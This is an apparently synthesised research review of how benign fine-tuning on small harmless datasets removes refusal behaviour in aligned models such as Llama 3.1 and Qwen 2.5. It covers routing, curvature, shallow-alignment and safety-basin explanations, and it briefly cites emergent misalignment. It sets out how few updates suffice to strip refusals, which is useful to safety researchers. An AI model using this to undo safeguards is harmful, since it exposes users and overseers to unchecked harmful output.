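# Which safety properties of a language model survive fine-tuning, and why

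## Safety properties, ways of adapting a model, and how change is measured

Developers build a large language model in stages. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which produces a *pretrained model*. Most then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces an *aligned model*, the kind used in chatbots. Anyone who has the weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes) or access to a provider's training service can then do *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further on their own data, such as customer emails or worked maths problems. Fine-tuning is *benign* when the data contain nothing harmful. It is very common because a little extra training often makes a general model much better at one job.

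Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. They gave the model 330 harmful requests before and after training. The share of responses that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from about one response to 53. With only one such response before training, the fiftyfold ratio is unreliable, and the rise of about 16 percentage points is the better measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained on the same data through OpenAI's service, went from 5.5% to 31.8%. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict. Researchers have since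 studied why harmless training on one subject undoes refusals on another, and whether it affects other safety properties in the same way.

### Two meanings of "base model"

Papers on fine-tuning usually compare the fine-tuned model with a "base model", a phrase that has two meanings. The older meaning is a pretrained model. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, use the phrase for BERT, an early language model with no safety training. The newer meaning is whichever checkpoint (saved set of weights) is being adapted, which is often an aligned model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that their "base model" already meets all of its developer's safety objectives, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses the phrase "aligned base model".

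The difference matters because a model that never learned to refuse has little refusal to lose. Most refusal studies therefore begin with an aligned model, but it isn't always clear whether a study did. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its two base models as instruction-tuned, but the checkpoints it links to lack the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral put on their instruction-tuned releases. If the links are right, the measured rise in harmful answers is partly due to pretrained models learning to answer questions in general, rather than aligned models losing their refusals. *Starting model* is the neutral term for the checkpoint from which adaptation begins, whether pretrained or aligned.

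### Refusal, robustness and calibration

The usual measure of refusal is the *attack success rate* (ASR). A researcher gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests, a judge labels each response safe or unsafe, and the ASR is the share labeled unsafe. The term is used even when no one is attacking the model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 6.2% for the aligned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 75.4% for the same model after training on 100 examples from Alpaca.

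An ASR is only as reliable as the method used to judge responses. The simplest method is to search for stock refusal phrases, but *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, whose style of refusing has changed, so it uses a second language model as the judge. It also runs 350 harmless prompts as a control, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR but be useless. Thresholds also differ between studies. Qi and colleagues counted only responses with the top harm score of 5, so their 16.1% can't be compared directly with the 75.4% of Guo and colleagues. Results also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning run with different random seeds, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged, in the worst case, from 0.73 to 0.82, so small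 differences between two methods that were each run once are unreliable.

*Robustness* is the ability to keep giving right answers when the inputs change. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors. Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy on inputs of a different kind from the training data, such as sketches for a model that learned from photographs. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, measured both in an image classifier. Their attack repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whatever direction raises the model's error, while keeping the total change too small for a person to notice. As they fine-tuned the classifier on Caltech-256, a set of photographs of everyday objects, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose to about 25% near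 step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Robustness to distribution shift, which they tested on another dataset, closely tracked ordinary accuracy and did not reverse in this way. So a good score on unfamiliar inputs is no evidence of a good score on deliberately altered ones, and a developer who measures only ordinary accuracy will miss the decline in adversarial robustness.

A model has good *calibration* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested pretrained models and their aligned versions on 22,267 factual questions, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to each token in its answer. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.018 for the pretrained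 Llama-3.1-8B and 0.262 for the aligned version. Here, the training that teaches a model to refuse also damages its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes pretrained models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and later training as harming their calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the gap persists across chat formats.

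Alignment creates most of a model's refusals, and later training can remove them. Calibration comes from pretraining, and alignment has already reduced it considerably before any customer fine-tunes the model. A claim that fine-tuning "preserves" either one therefore means little unless we know which starting model the comparison uses.

### Ways of adapting a model

*Full fine-tuning* lets training change every weight. If θ is the list of all the model's weights, the fine-tuned model has weights θ + Δθ, where Δθ is as long as θ. Each task therefore needs its own complete copy of the model. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT) methods train only a small set of parameters, either added to the model or selected from its existing weights.

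The most popular of these is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the *rank*, which the user sets low. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters as r × (d + k). For example, a 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/128 of the original number. Training begins with B at zero, so BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like the starting model. In practice, BA is multiplied by a constant α/r, so raising α increases the effect of the same B and A. After training, the developer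 can permanently add the scaled product to W, and the resulting model runs as fast as the original.

The low rank of BA restricts the number of independent directions in which W can change. BA can still alter all 16.8 million entries of W, and the formula does not limit the size of the change.

*Adapters*, the method of Houlsby and colleagues, keep the original weights fixed and insert small new layers between the existing ones. Each adapter reduces the d numbers passing through the network to a much smaller number m, applies a simple nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers, and adds it to the adapter's input. This takes 2md + d + m parameters, or 135,184 for d = 4096 and m = 16, about the same as the LoRA example. Adapters have almost no effect at first, so training again starts from the original model's behaviour. On GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, they came within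 0.4 percentage points of full fine-tuning.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduced *IA3*, which trains even fewer parameters and only scales existing signals up or down. In every layer, it learns three lists of multipliers: one for the "keys" and one for the "values" of the attention mechanism (the part of the network that moves information between words), and one for the inner signals of the feed-forward part. All multipliers start at one. IA3 trains about 0.02% of the parameters of a three-billion-parameter model, according to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to PEFT methods.

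*Prompt tuning* leaves the network's weights unchanged. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a few artificial "words" in front of every input and trained only the numbers that represent those words. Five of these words had 20,480 parameters in total, compared with 11 billion in the model. With a longer prompt, the method matched full fine-tuning of the 11-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of language understanding, but it did worse than full fine-tuning on smaller models.

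Researchers designed these methods to save memory and storage, and tested them mostly on models without safety training. If one of them also protects refusal, that is a side effect and needs separate evidence. Some caution is warranted, because *RefusalGuard* reports that standard LoRA training on grade-school maths problems still weakened refusal substantially.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

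The simplest measure of change is *weight-space distance*, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the new and old weights. This is the Euclidean length of the change, written ‖Δθ‖. It takes little compute and needs no test data, but it misses the effect of prompt tuning, which changes what the model writes without changing any weights. A deeper problem is that Euclidean length treats all parameters as equally important, when some may affect the output far less than others. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (Pierrot, Perrin and Sigaud, 2018) makes this point in a general setting.

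The alternative is to compare outputs. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. The *KL divergence* is the average, over responses sampled from the old model, of the logarithm of the ratio of the old model's probability to the new model's. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new model assigns less probability to the old model's likely responses.

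The KL divergence also depends on the prompts over which it is averaged. Springer and colleagues prove that if the starting model is ideal at some skill, such as refusing, then the loss of that skill (measured as a drop in the log-probability of ideal responses) equals the KL divergence averaged over the prompts that belong to the skill. No real model meets this assumption, which they call idealized, but even in practice a small KL divergence on maths problems does not guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

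*Fisher information* connects the two measures. For every weight, one can ask how much the log-probability of a response would change if that weight moved slightly. These sensitivities form a long list g, the gradient. The Fisher information matrix F is the average of g gᵀ (the table of all products of pairs of sensitivities) over responses that the model itself would give. For a small change in the weights,

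KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

There is no linear term in Δθ because KL divergence is zero when the parameters have not moved and can never be negative, so the starting point is a minimum, where the slope is zero. *FAdam* (2024) gives the algebra. The remaining term depends on the curvature at that minimum, which is F. The largest eigenvalue of F is the curvature in the direction where the curvature is greatest, and is called the *sharpness*.

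A toy model with two weights shows that steps of the same length can change behavior by very different amounts. The model refuses a certain harmful request with probability σ(10θ₁ + 0.1θ₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At θ₁ = 0.3 and θ₂ = 0, it refuses 95.3% of the time. Lowering θ₂ by 0.1 reduces the refusal rate to 95.2%, while lowering θ₁ by 0.1 instead reduces it to 88.1%. The Fisher information at the starting point is about 4.5 along θ₁ and 0.00045 along θ₂, so the formula gives a KL divergence ten thousand times higher for the step along θ₁.

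Suppose the model's answers to arithmetic questions depend on the same two weights, with the coefficients swapped. The step that lowered refusal by seven points would hardly change its arithmetic performance, and someone who tested only arithmetic would think the model hadn't changed.

However, the formula is accurate only for small changes in the weights. If θ₁ falls by 0.3, the toy model refuses only half the time, and the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.20 when the true value is 0.50. Curvature at the starting point can therefore mislead about a long training run, even when it is measured perfectly. For real models, it is only approximated. The full matrix for eight billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries, so Guo and colleagues compute it separately for individual blocks of the network. They also use fixed target answers in place of the model's own. The KL formula holds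 for this variant, the *empirical* Fisher, only to the extent that the model's own answers resemble the targets.

Other researchers test the weights around a model directly, without computing the matrix. They look for a *safety basin*, a region around an aligned model in which refusal hardly changes, or for a *loss barrier*, a rise in the loss along the straight line between two models. Explanations of lost refusal differ on which of these quantities matters. If what matters is how far the weights move, a small enough change should be safe whatever the data, but if it is curvature, a small change in the wrong direction is enough to do the damage, and a large change in another direction may do none.

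## One hundred harmless examples and the loss of refusal in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5

The rise from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama's attack success rate is one result from a set of experiments in which Guo and colleagues varied the model, the harmless data and the amount of earlier safety training. They then examined the network's internals to look for the cause.

The experiment used two aligned models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions. The first was the model as released. The second, Align-256, had extra safety training on 256 examples. The third, Align-10k, had extra training on about 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o. Every version was then fine-tuned, with all weights free to change, on 100 examples from Alpaca or from Dolly, a similar collection of everyday instructions with human-written answers. Training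 took five passes through the 100 examples in batches of 20, for a total of only 25 weight updates.

The test was HEx-PHI, a list of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4o mini judged the responses. Each figure is an average over two random seeds.

| Model | Version | ASR before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
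| Llama 3.1 | Align-256 | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Align-10k | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | As released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Align-256 | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Align-10k | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

More safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of refusal. Align-256 started at a perfect score and ended worse than the released model in all four comparisons. Align-10k ended better than the released model in three of the four, but its best result was still 59.6%. With only two seeds, the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance, but a rise from 0% to 60% or more is not.

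The method of safety training made little difference either. Align-256 and Align-10k learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. Guo and colleagues also prepared a Llama model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Its ASR rose from 0% to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples, and only to 67.9% after 5,000.

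The measured damage depends on the test. On StrongReject, another list of harmful requests, Align-10k Llama refused 90.5% before fine-tuning and 47.0% after it, while the released Llama refused 44.8% without fine-tuning. On this test, the 100 examples cancelled the extra safety training but did no visible harm beyond that. On HEx-PHI, the same procedure left the model far less safe than the released Llama. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found more generally that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of benchmark and judge.

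### How much knowledge the same training cost

Guo and colleagues argue that refusal is much more fragile than knowledge. For a fair comparison, they trained each model on SciQ, a set of science questions, and then on the same kind of 100-example Alpaca sample. Llama's accuracy on SciQ fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. The Align models, which had recently been trained to refuse, lost far more of their refusal than these models lost of their SciQ accuracy.

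The wider test of knowledge is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. After 25 updates on harmless data, Qwen's score fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and Llama's from 68.6% to 55.0%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama lost 31% of its margin over guessing, while the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 93.8% to 24.6%, a relative loss of 74%. For Qwen, the corresponding losses were 9% and 61%. Refusal was more fragile than knowledge in both models, but Llama's knowledge loss was too large to call mild, as the abstract does.

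Nothing in Alpaca should make a model worse at chemistry questions, so Llama's drop suggests that the training itself was rough. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) dispute that harmless fine-tuning must damage safety. They fine-tuned Llama models on Alpaca, Dolly and a third dataset. They cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%, without losing performance on the task, by choosing a better learning rate (the size of each update), batch size and number of updates. They counted refusals by keyword, a crude method, but the comparison suggests that some of the 75.4% is due to the training settings. Guo and colleagues themselves found much smaller losses when they trained with LoRA, though they also changed the learning rate and batch size.

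The judge can also mislabel a damaged model's replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and some then replied to harmful requests with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, labeled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. This is less of a concern after 100 Alpaca examples, because Alpaca's answers are ordinary prose, than after 5,000, when the released Llama scored 28.0% on MMLU, barely above guessing.

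### Whether a few conflicting examples are to blame

Training on an example changes the weights in the direction, given by the gradient, that makes its answer more likely. If the same change also makes refusals less likely, the example conflicts with safety. Earlier researchers proposed that a minority of harmless-looking examples conflict strongly and cause most of the loss of refusal. If so, fine-tuning on a dataset without those examples should leave refusal mostly intact.

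Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on 100 Alpaca examples with especially low conflict, chosen using each of two published rankings. With random examples, the attack success rates were 76.2% for the released version, 83.0% for Align-256 and 63.4% for Align-10k. With low-conflict examples, the rates were, in the same order, 52.7%, 54.2% and 54.6% under one ranking, and 66.7%, 61.8% and 70.6% under the other. Even with low-conflict examples, every version still answered more than half of the harmful requests.

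They conclude that conflict affects how severe the loss is but is not necessary for it. The better ranking reduced the ASR of Align-256 by 29 points, which supports the first claim well. The experiment doesn't establish the second, because the rankings only find the examples with the least conflict in Alpaca. If nearly every Alpaca example conflicts with refusal a little, then the lowest-ranked hundred do too, and 25 updates in a similar direction could be enough to cause the loss. The experiment does rule out a few unusual examples as the cause of most of the loss.

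An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests that a widespread conflict might consist of differences between a dataset's answers and those the model would have given. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones generated by Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned that model on them. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, and on Dolly it even fell after one epoch. The questions and the training method were the same, so most of the damage must come from the difference in answers.

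### Where in the network refusal fails

Guo and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal to a failure of *routing*. In their account, a model learns to represent harmful content during pretraining, and safety training then connects those representations to refusals. Harmless fine-tuning breaks the connection near the network's output but leaves the representations in place. They support this with measurements of curvature, a reading of the model's intermediate states, and an experiment that swaps those states between models.

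To measure the curvature, they estimated the Fisher information of individual weight matrices on 100 harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, and on 100 SciQ questions with the correct answers. Each eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix gives the curvature in one direction. Before any extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusal, and 27% for SciQ. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. Refusal thus seems to depend on fewer directions in weight space, though some of the difference may arise because refusals are worded more alike than answers to science questions. A count of the important directions showed a smaller contrast, with 8 for refusal and 11 for SciQ.

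Extra safety training then reduced the curvature for refusal, lowering the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the curvature fell further in the middle layers but rose in the last layer. The change was largest in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix, where the largest eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for SciQ. Guo and colleagues infer that fine-tuning makes the last stage of the computation that produces refusal fragile.

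This inference has a weakness, because their estimate uses fixed refusals as targets, and they took the harmful requests from the same data that had trained Align-10k. A model that already gives the target a high probability has little left to learn from it, so its gradient is small and the estimated curvature is small too. In the toy model used earlier, where the probability of refusing is p = σ(10θ₁ + 0.1θ₂), this kind of estimate gives a curvature of

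100(1 − p)²

along θ₁. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the estimate rises from 0.01 to 1. That is a hundredfold "sharpening", yet the link between θ₁ and refusal has not changed at all. The flattening may therefore partly show that the model had learned its training examples, and the later sharpening may be a *result* of lost refusal and not its cause. But a general loss of fit would not obviously make the last layer sharper while the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the change is still informative.

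For the intermediate states, they used a method called the *logit lens*. A language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and after the last layer it converts them into a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The logit lens applies that final conversion early, to see which tokens would win if the network stopped there. Guo and colleagues did this at the point where the model is about to produce the first token of its answer to a harmful request. After each layer they computed

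margin = highest score of a refusal token − highest score of a compliance token

In the aligned model, the margin becomes positive near the output, so the model refuses. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rises earlier and goes higher, so the margin never becomes positive and the model complies.

A logit lens shows only a correlation. *Activation patching* tests for causes by running two models on the same prompt and copying an intermediate state from one into the other. Copying the state after the last layer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference in margin. The reverse swap made the aligned model's margin negative.

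The 96.9% figure is weak evidence that the damage is in the late layers. Only the conversion into token scores follows the last layer, so copying that layer's state would restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage was. Patching earlier layers gives better evidence. The effect was smaller and grew with depth, and the fine-tuned model's late layers still pushed the answer toward compliance when they received a state from the middle of the aligned model. This points to the late layers, though they also use states from the rest of the prompt, which still came from the fine-tuned model.

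### How easily refusal comes back

If fine-tuning only breaks a connection, a few examples should be enough to repair it. Guo and colleagues found that after the 100-example fine-tuning, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Lost knowledge did not return in the same way. Align-256 Llama's MMLU score was 30.6% after the 5,000-example fine-tuning and 32.7% after the repair.

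Such quick relearning suggests that something useful survived, but a few examples might be enough to teach any model of this kind to refuse, even one never trained to do so. Repeating the repair on a pretrained model would help to separate these explanations. The repaired model might also have begun to refuse harmless requests, which the multiple-choice and yes/no tests run after the repair would not reveal. On BoolQ, a test of reading comprehension, the repair lowered Align-10k Llama's score by 11 points and Align-10k Qwen's by 13.

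Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that recognition of harm survives, because they measured it directly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they compared a model's internal states at two places in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the request, the states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

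They then altered the states to check that these were different signals. They gave the model a harmless request and asked whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the state in the "harmfulness" direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing it in the "refusal" direction generally left the answer at no, although the same push makes models refuse harmless requests. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged in models deliberately trained to accept harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples is milder, so the signal probably survives that too.

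In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced a model's ability to produce harmful answers by setting at most about 0.001% of its weights to zero. The model could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks. Both results show that recognizing harm is separate from acting on that recognition, as the routing explanation requires, though neither comes from benign fine-tuning.

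### The first few words of the answer

The routing explanation fits an earlier finding about which part of an answer safety training affects. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how an answer begins. They call this *shallow* alignment, where depth means position in the text, not in the network's layers.

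The openings are also very uniform. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI. An answer that begins this way tends to continue as a refusal. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

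They suggest that ordinary safety training gives a model little chance to learn refusal beyond the opening of an answer. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, a model that consistently opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is nothing later in the answer to correct.

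The results for pretrained models weaken one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They found that starting the fine-tuned model's answers with a refusal such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for Align-256 Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% for Align-10k, and took this as a sign that safety-related representations had survived. But a model doesn't need to recognize harm to continue a refusal. The same method works on models that never had safety training, perhaps because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help.

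Qi and colleagues' work on shallow alignment also includes a possible explanation for why harmless data disturbs refusals. Aligned models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but most datasets for a specific task go straight to the answer. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so the gradient on the first few tokens is large and the early updates change the model's predictions for them a lot. Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also disrupt refusals, which depend on the same positions. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of conversations, the ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 updates, but only to 25.5% after more than 600. On a dataset of database queries, it was 13.6% after 10 updates and 14.9% at the end. Guo and colleagues saw the same early jump followed by little change.

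Most ordinary examples would share this conflict, and the low-conflict experiment could not rule that out. The conflict would also explain why Fraser and colleagues saw so little damage when they trained a model on its own answers, since those already begin the way the model is likely to begin. None of these studies tested that link directly.

Qi and colleagues tested whether protecting the first tokens of a response preserves refusal. They changed the training objective to resist changes in the model's probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. After fine-tuning on the conversation summaries, the attack success rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good. Weak resistance on every token did nearly as well, at 3.9%, so restraining the updates in general may be enough when the data are harmless. The extra protection for the first tokens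 made a clear difference only when the training data were harmful.

The loss also varies greatly between models. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same summaries, Google's aligned Gemma-1.1-7B-IT went only from 1.8% to 2.0%. It was trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the small change could be due to either the model or the lower learning rate.

### Larger models and other languages

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024 and, with 7 to 8 billion weights, are small by current standards. Guo and colleagues say they do not know whether their explanation holds for the largest models. They also did not test models that had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many developers use.

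Orgad and colleagues ran their main experiments on models a few times larger, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. In all three, setting the selected weights to zero greatly reduced harmful answers and did little damage to general abilities. A separate mechanism for harmful answers is therefore not limited to the smallest models, but the result does not show how easily harmless fine-tuning would undo refusal in the larger ones.

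The closest evidence on much larger models concerns a different failure, *emergent misalignment*, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security holes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it was more severe in larger models (a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity) and occurred consistently only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Insecure code is not harmless data, so this is weak evidence about the effects of training on Alpaca or Dolly, but it is a reason not to assume that size protects a model from the side effects of fine-tuning.

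Guo and colleagues also trained and tested only in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models fine-tuned on harmless data in nine languages. The rate at which models complied with harmful requests rose fourfold in some settings, and it depended on the languages used for both training and testing. Training in other languages often changed the models' internal states less than training in English did, but it could still make a model comply too readily or refuse too much.

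## Random changes to the weights and the safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of aligned models at random, without any training. Refusal survived fairly large changes and then failed abruptly. This suggests that safety training does not leave the weights at a point where almost any change breaks refusal, even though 25 updates on harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Peng, Chen and colleagues named the region in which refusal survives the *safety basin*, and proposed that fine-tuning does its harm by moving a model out of it.

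### A flat region with a steep edge

The four models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. For each, Peng and colleagues drew a random number for every weight from a normal distribution, which gave a random direction d. Layers differ in scale, so a change that is tiny for one layer could be huge for another. They therefore rescaled d separately in each layer i:

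d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

The changed model has weights θ + αd̂, where α sets the size of the change relative to each layer's own weights. At α = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth the size of that layer's weights. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 and at each step gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful.

In all four models, the attack success rate stayed near its original level around α = 0 and then rose almost like a step. Varying two random directions at once produced the same shape, and Llama-2-13B-Chat had a wider basin than the 7B model. *AsFT* (2025) later formally defined the basin as the set of changes along two random directions that keep the attack success rate below a chosen threshold.

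Some of the rise comes from gibberish rather than a meaningful loss of refusal. Llama 2 produced gibberish at α = ±0.5, and the keyword search counts it as harmful because it contains no refusal phrase. Replacing the keyword search with Llama Guard 2 gave a similar curve, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard also labels many meaningless replies unsafe. Better evidence of a real loss of refusal is that Llama 2's text stayed fluent until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. At α = −0.25, it solved a simple arithmetic problem and also complied with a harmful request. At α = +0.25, it refused the harmful request but failed the arithmetic problem, replying that the question was unclear. These are single responses, but they suggest that refusal can fail before other abilities on one side of the starting model and after them on the other.

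Peng and colleagues also followed the straight line from the pretrained Llama-2-7B to its chat version. Moving back along this line partly undoes the safety training, so it is a more demanding test than moving in a random direction. Even so, the refusal rate stayed flat near the chat model. This is a weaker property than linear mode connectivity, which concerns the whole line between two models. With the chat model's prompt format, the pretrained model's ASR was below 100% because the model often repeated the safety instructions in the prompt, and the keyword search counted the repetition as a refusal.

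### The VISAGE score

To compare basins, Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE. For changes along one random direction, it is

VISAGE = average of [100 − ASR(α)], for α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, subject to ASR(α) < 100

The scores are means over three random directions, as using more hardly changed the result. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. Llama 3 has no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) of its own, and scored 90.4 with Llama 2's. The paper gives Vicuna's score as 73.3 in one part and 77.4 in another.

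The condition at the end of the formula excludes every point at which the ASR is 100, so models with basins of different widths can get the same score. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 in both directions, another refuses everything up to 0.4, and both answer everything beyond that. Taken literally, the formula gives both a perfect 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work. But if fine-tuning does harm by moving a model out of its basin, width should be the more useful measure.

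The score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the default prompt from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 lowered its VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8 without changing any weights. A model's safety basin therefore depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and a company that fine-tunes a model usually replaces the prompt too.

Peng and colleagues present VISAGE as a way to predict, before any fine-tuning, how much refusal a model will lose. Their evidence is a comparison of Llama 2 and Vicuna after both had trained on small sets of harmful examples. Llama 2, which had the higher VISAGE score, had an ASR 1.3 to 4.0 points lower than Vicuna's on the full AdvBench list. A score with no predictive power would rank two models correctly half the time. Llama 2 also refused slightly more before the training, so the models' original ASRs would have predicted the same order.

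In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, chosen either at random or by the size of the gradient each example produced in the aligned model.

| Model | Training examples | VISAGE | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% |
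| Qwen 2.5 | Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Large gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | Medium gradients | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Large gradients | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, a lower VISAGE after training was associated with a higher ASR. This is partly by construction, since a model that refuses less at α = 0 will usually have a lower average around that point. But VISAGE fell by more than the ASR rose, so models with weights near the fine-tuned ones had also become less safe.

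The VISAGE score predicted ASR poorly. Qwen began with the higher score and ended with the higher ASR in all three cases. This evidence against the score is inconclusive because Bach and colleagues adjusted the range of α separately for each model, and the two starting scores may not be on the same scale.

A more basic reason to doubt that any such score can rank models by risk is that it ignores the training data. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 lost more refusal than Qwen 2.5 after training on Alpaca, and less after training on Dolly. VISAGE ranks the two models the same way for both datasets, so it must be wrong for one of them. Guo and colleagues had only two seeds, so chance could explain the reversal, but the amount of harm plausibly depends on the data as well as on the model. VISAGE is better supported as a description of a model after training.

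### Why random directions are a poor guide to training

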